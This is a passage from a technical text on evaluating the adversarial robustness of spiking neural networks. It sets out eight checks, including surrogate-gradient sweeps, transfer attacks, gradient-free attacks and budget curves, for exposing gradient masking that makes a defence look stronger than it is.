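Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking: single-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, attacks with no limit on perturbation size succeed less than 100% of the time, random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, and a larger perturbation budget doesn't raise the success rate. Other researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that the list doesn't cover every case of masking. The following steps, which build on the list for spiking networks, can expose a bad evaluation, but passing them all doesn't prove that a network is robust.

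1. Count the inputs whose gradient is zero everywhere, at the first step and during the attack. This reveals attacks that have no direction to follow, as happened with most MNIST digits in Liang and colleagues' tests. The share of zero entries is also worth recording, because FGSM leaves those pixels alone.

2. Sweep the surrogate's shape and width, and count an input as broken if any version works. This reveals a surrogate that doesn't suit the network. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that using only the training surrogate may give a false sense of security. A specialised surrogate isn't a substitute for the sweep: in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023), one network kept 26.5% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with RGA but 19.7% under several surrogates. The backward pass should always use the network's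 true weights.

3. Raise the number of iterations until success levels off. This reveals an unfinished search. If a single step works better than many, the iterative attack has got stuck, and a different step rule or random starting points may help. The cost is moderate. The text of Wang and colleagues' supplement describes the 15.4 seconds quoted earlier for ASSG as the time for 100 steps on 256 images, although the table's heading calls it a training epoch. At that speed, 100 steps on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images take about ten minutes.

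4. With random encoding, average the gradient over several encodings and increase their number until success stops rising. This reveals robustness that comes only from a noisy gradient. The evaluator should then test each attacked image on fresh encodings, because a network with random input also makes some mistakes by chance.

5. Transfer attacks from other networks, including a conventional one with the same layout. If these succeed on inputs that the white-box attack could not break, the network's own gradient is misleading. The transferred attacks should use the whole budget instead of stopping as soon as they fool the source network.

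6. Run an attack that needs no gradient. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* uses Square Attack, a random search that needs only the network's outputs. Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling 100,000 or more random points within the budget. Success here reveals damaging inputs that every surrogate missed. Failure is harder to interpret, especially if the network's scores are spike counts. With four time steps, an output neuron that fires at most once per step has only five possible counts, so many useful changes leave the score the same and the search gets no guidance.

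7. Remove the limit on the budget and confirm that success reaches 100%. Anything less reveals a faulty attack, since the attacker can now replace the image with one from another class. The test works even at ε = 0.5, where the attacker can turn every image uniformly grey. With direct encoding, the network gives all grey images the same label, so an attack on ten equally common classes should succeed about 90% of the time or more. Retiming is an exception. It preserves the spike count on every line, so a successful change may not exist even without a limit on the shifts.

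8. Report success over a range of budgets, from zero to the point where it reaches 100%. A curve that falls reveals a failed search, as in Yu and colleagues' retiming results. The evaluator can repair the curve by carrying successful inputs over to the larger budgets. A full curve also reveals whether a defence helps only at the budget used in training, which a single result at 8/255 would hide.
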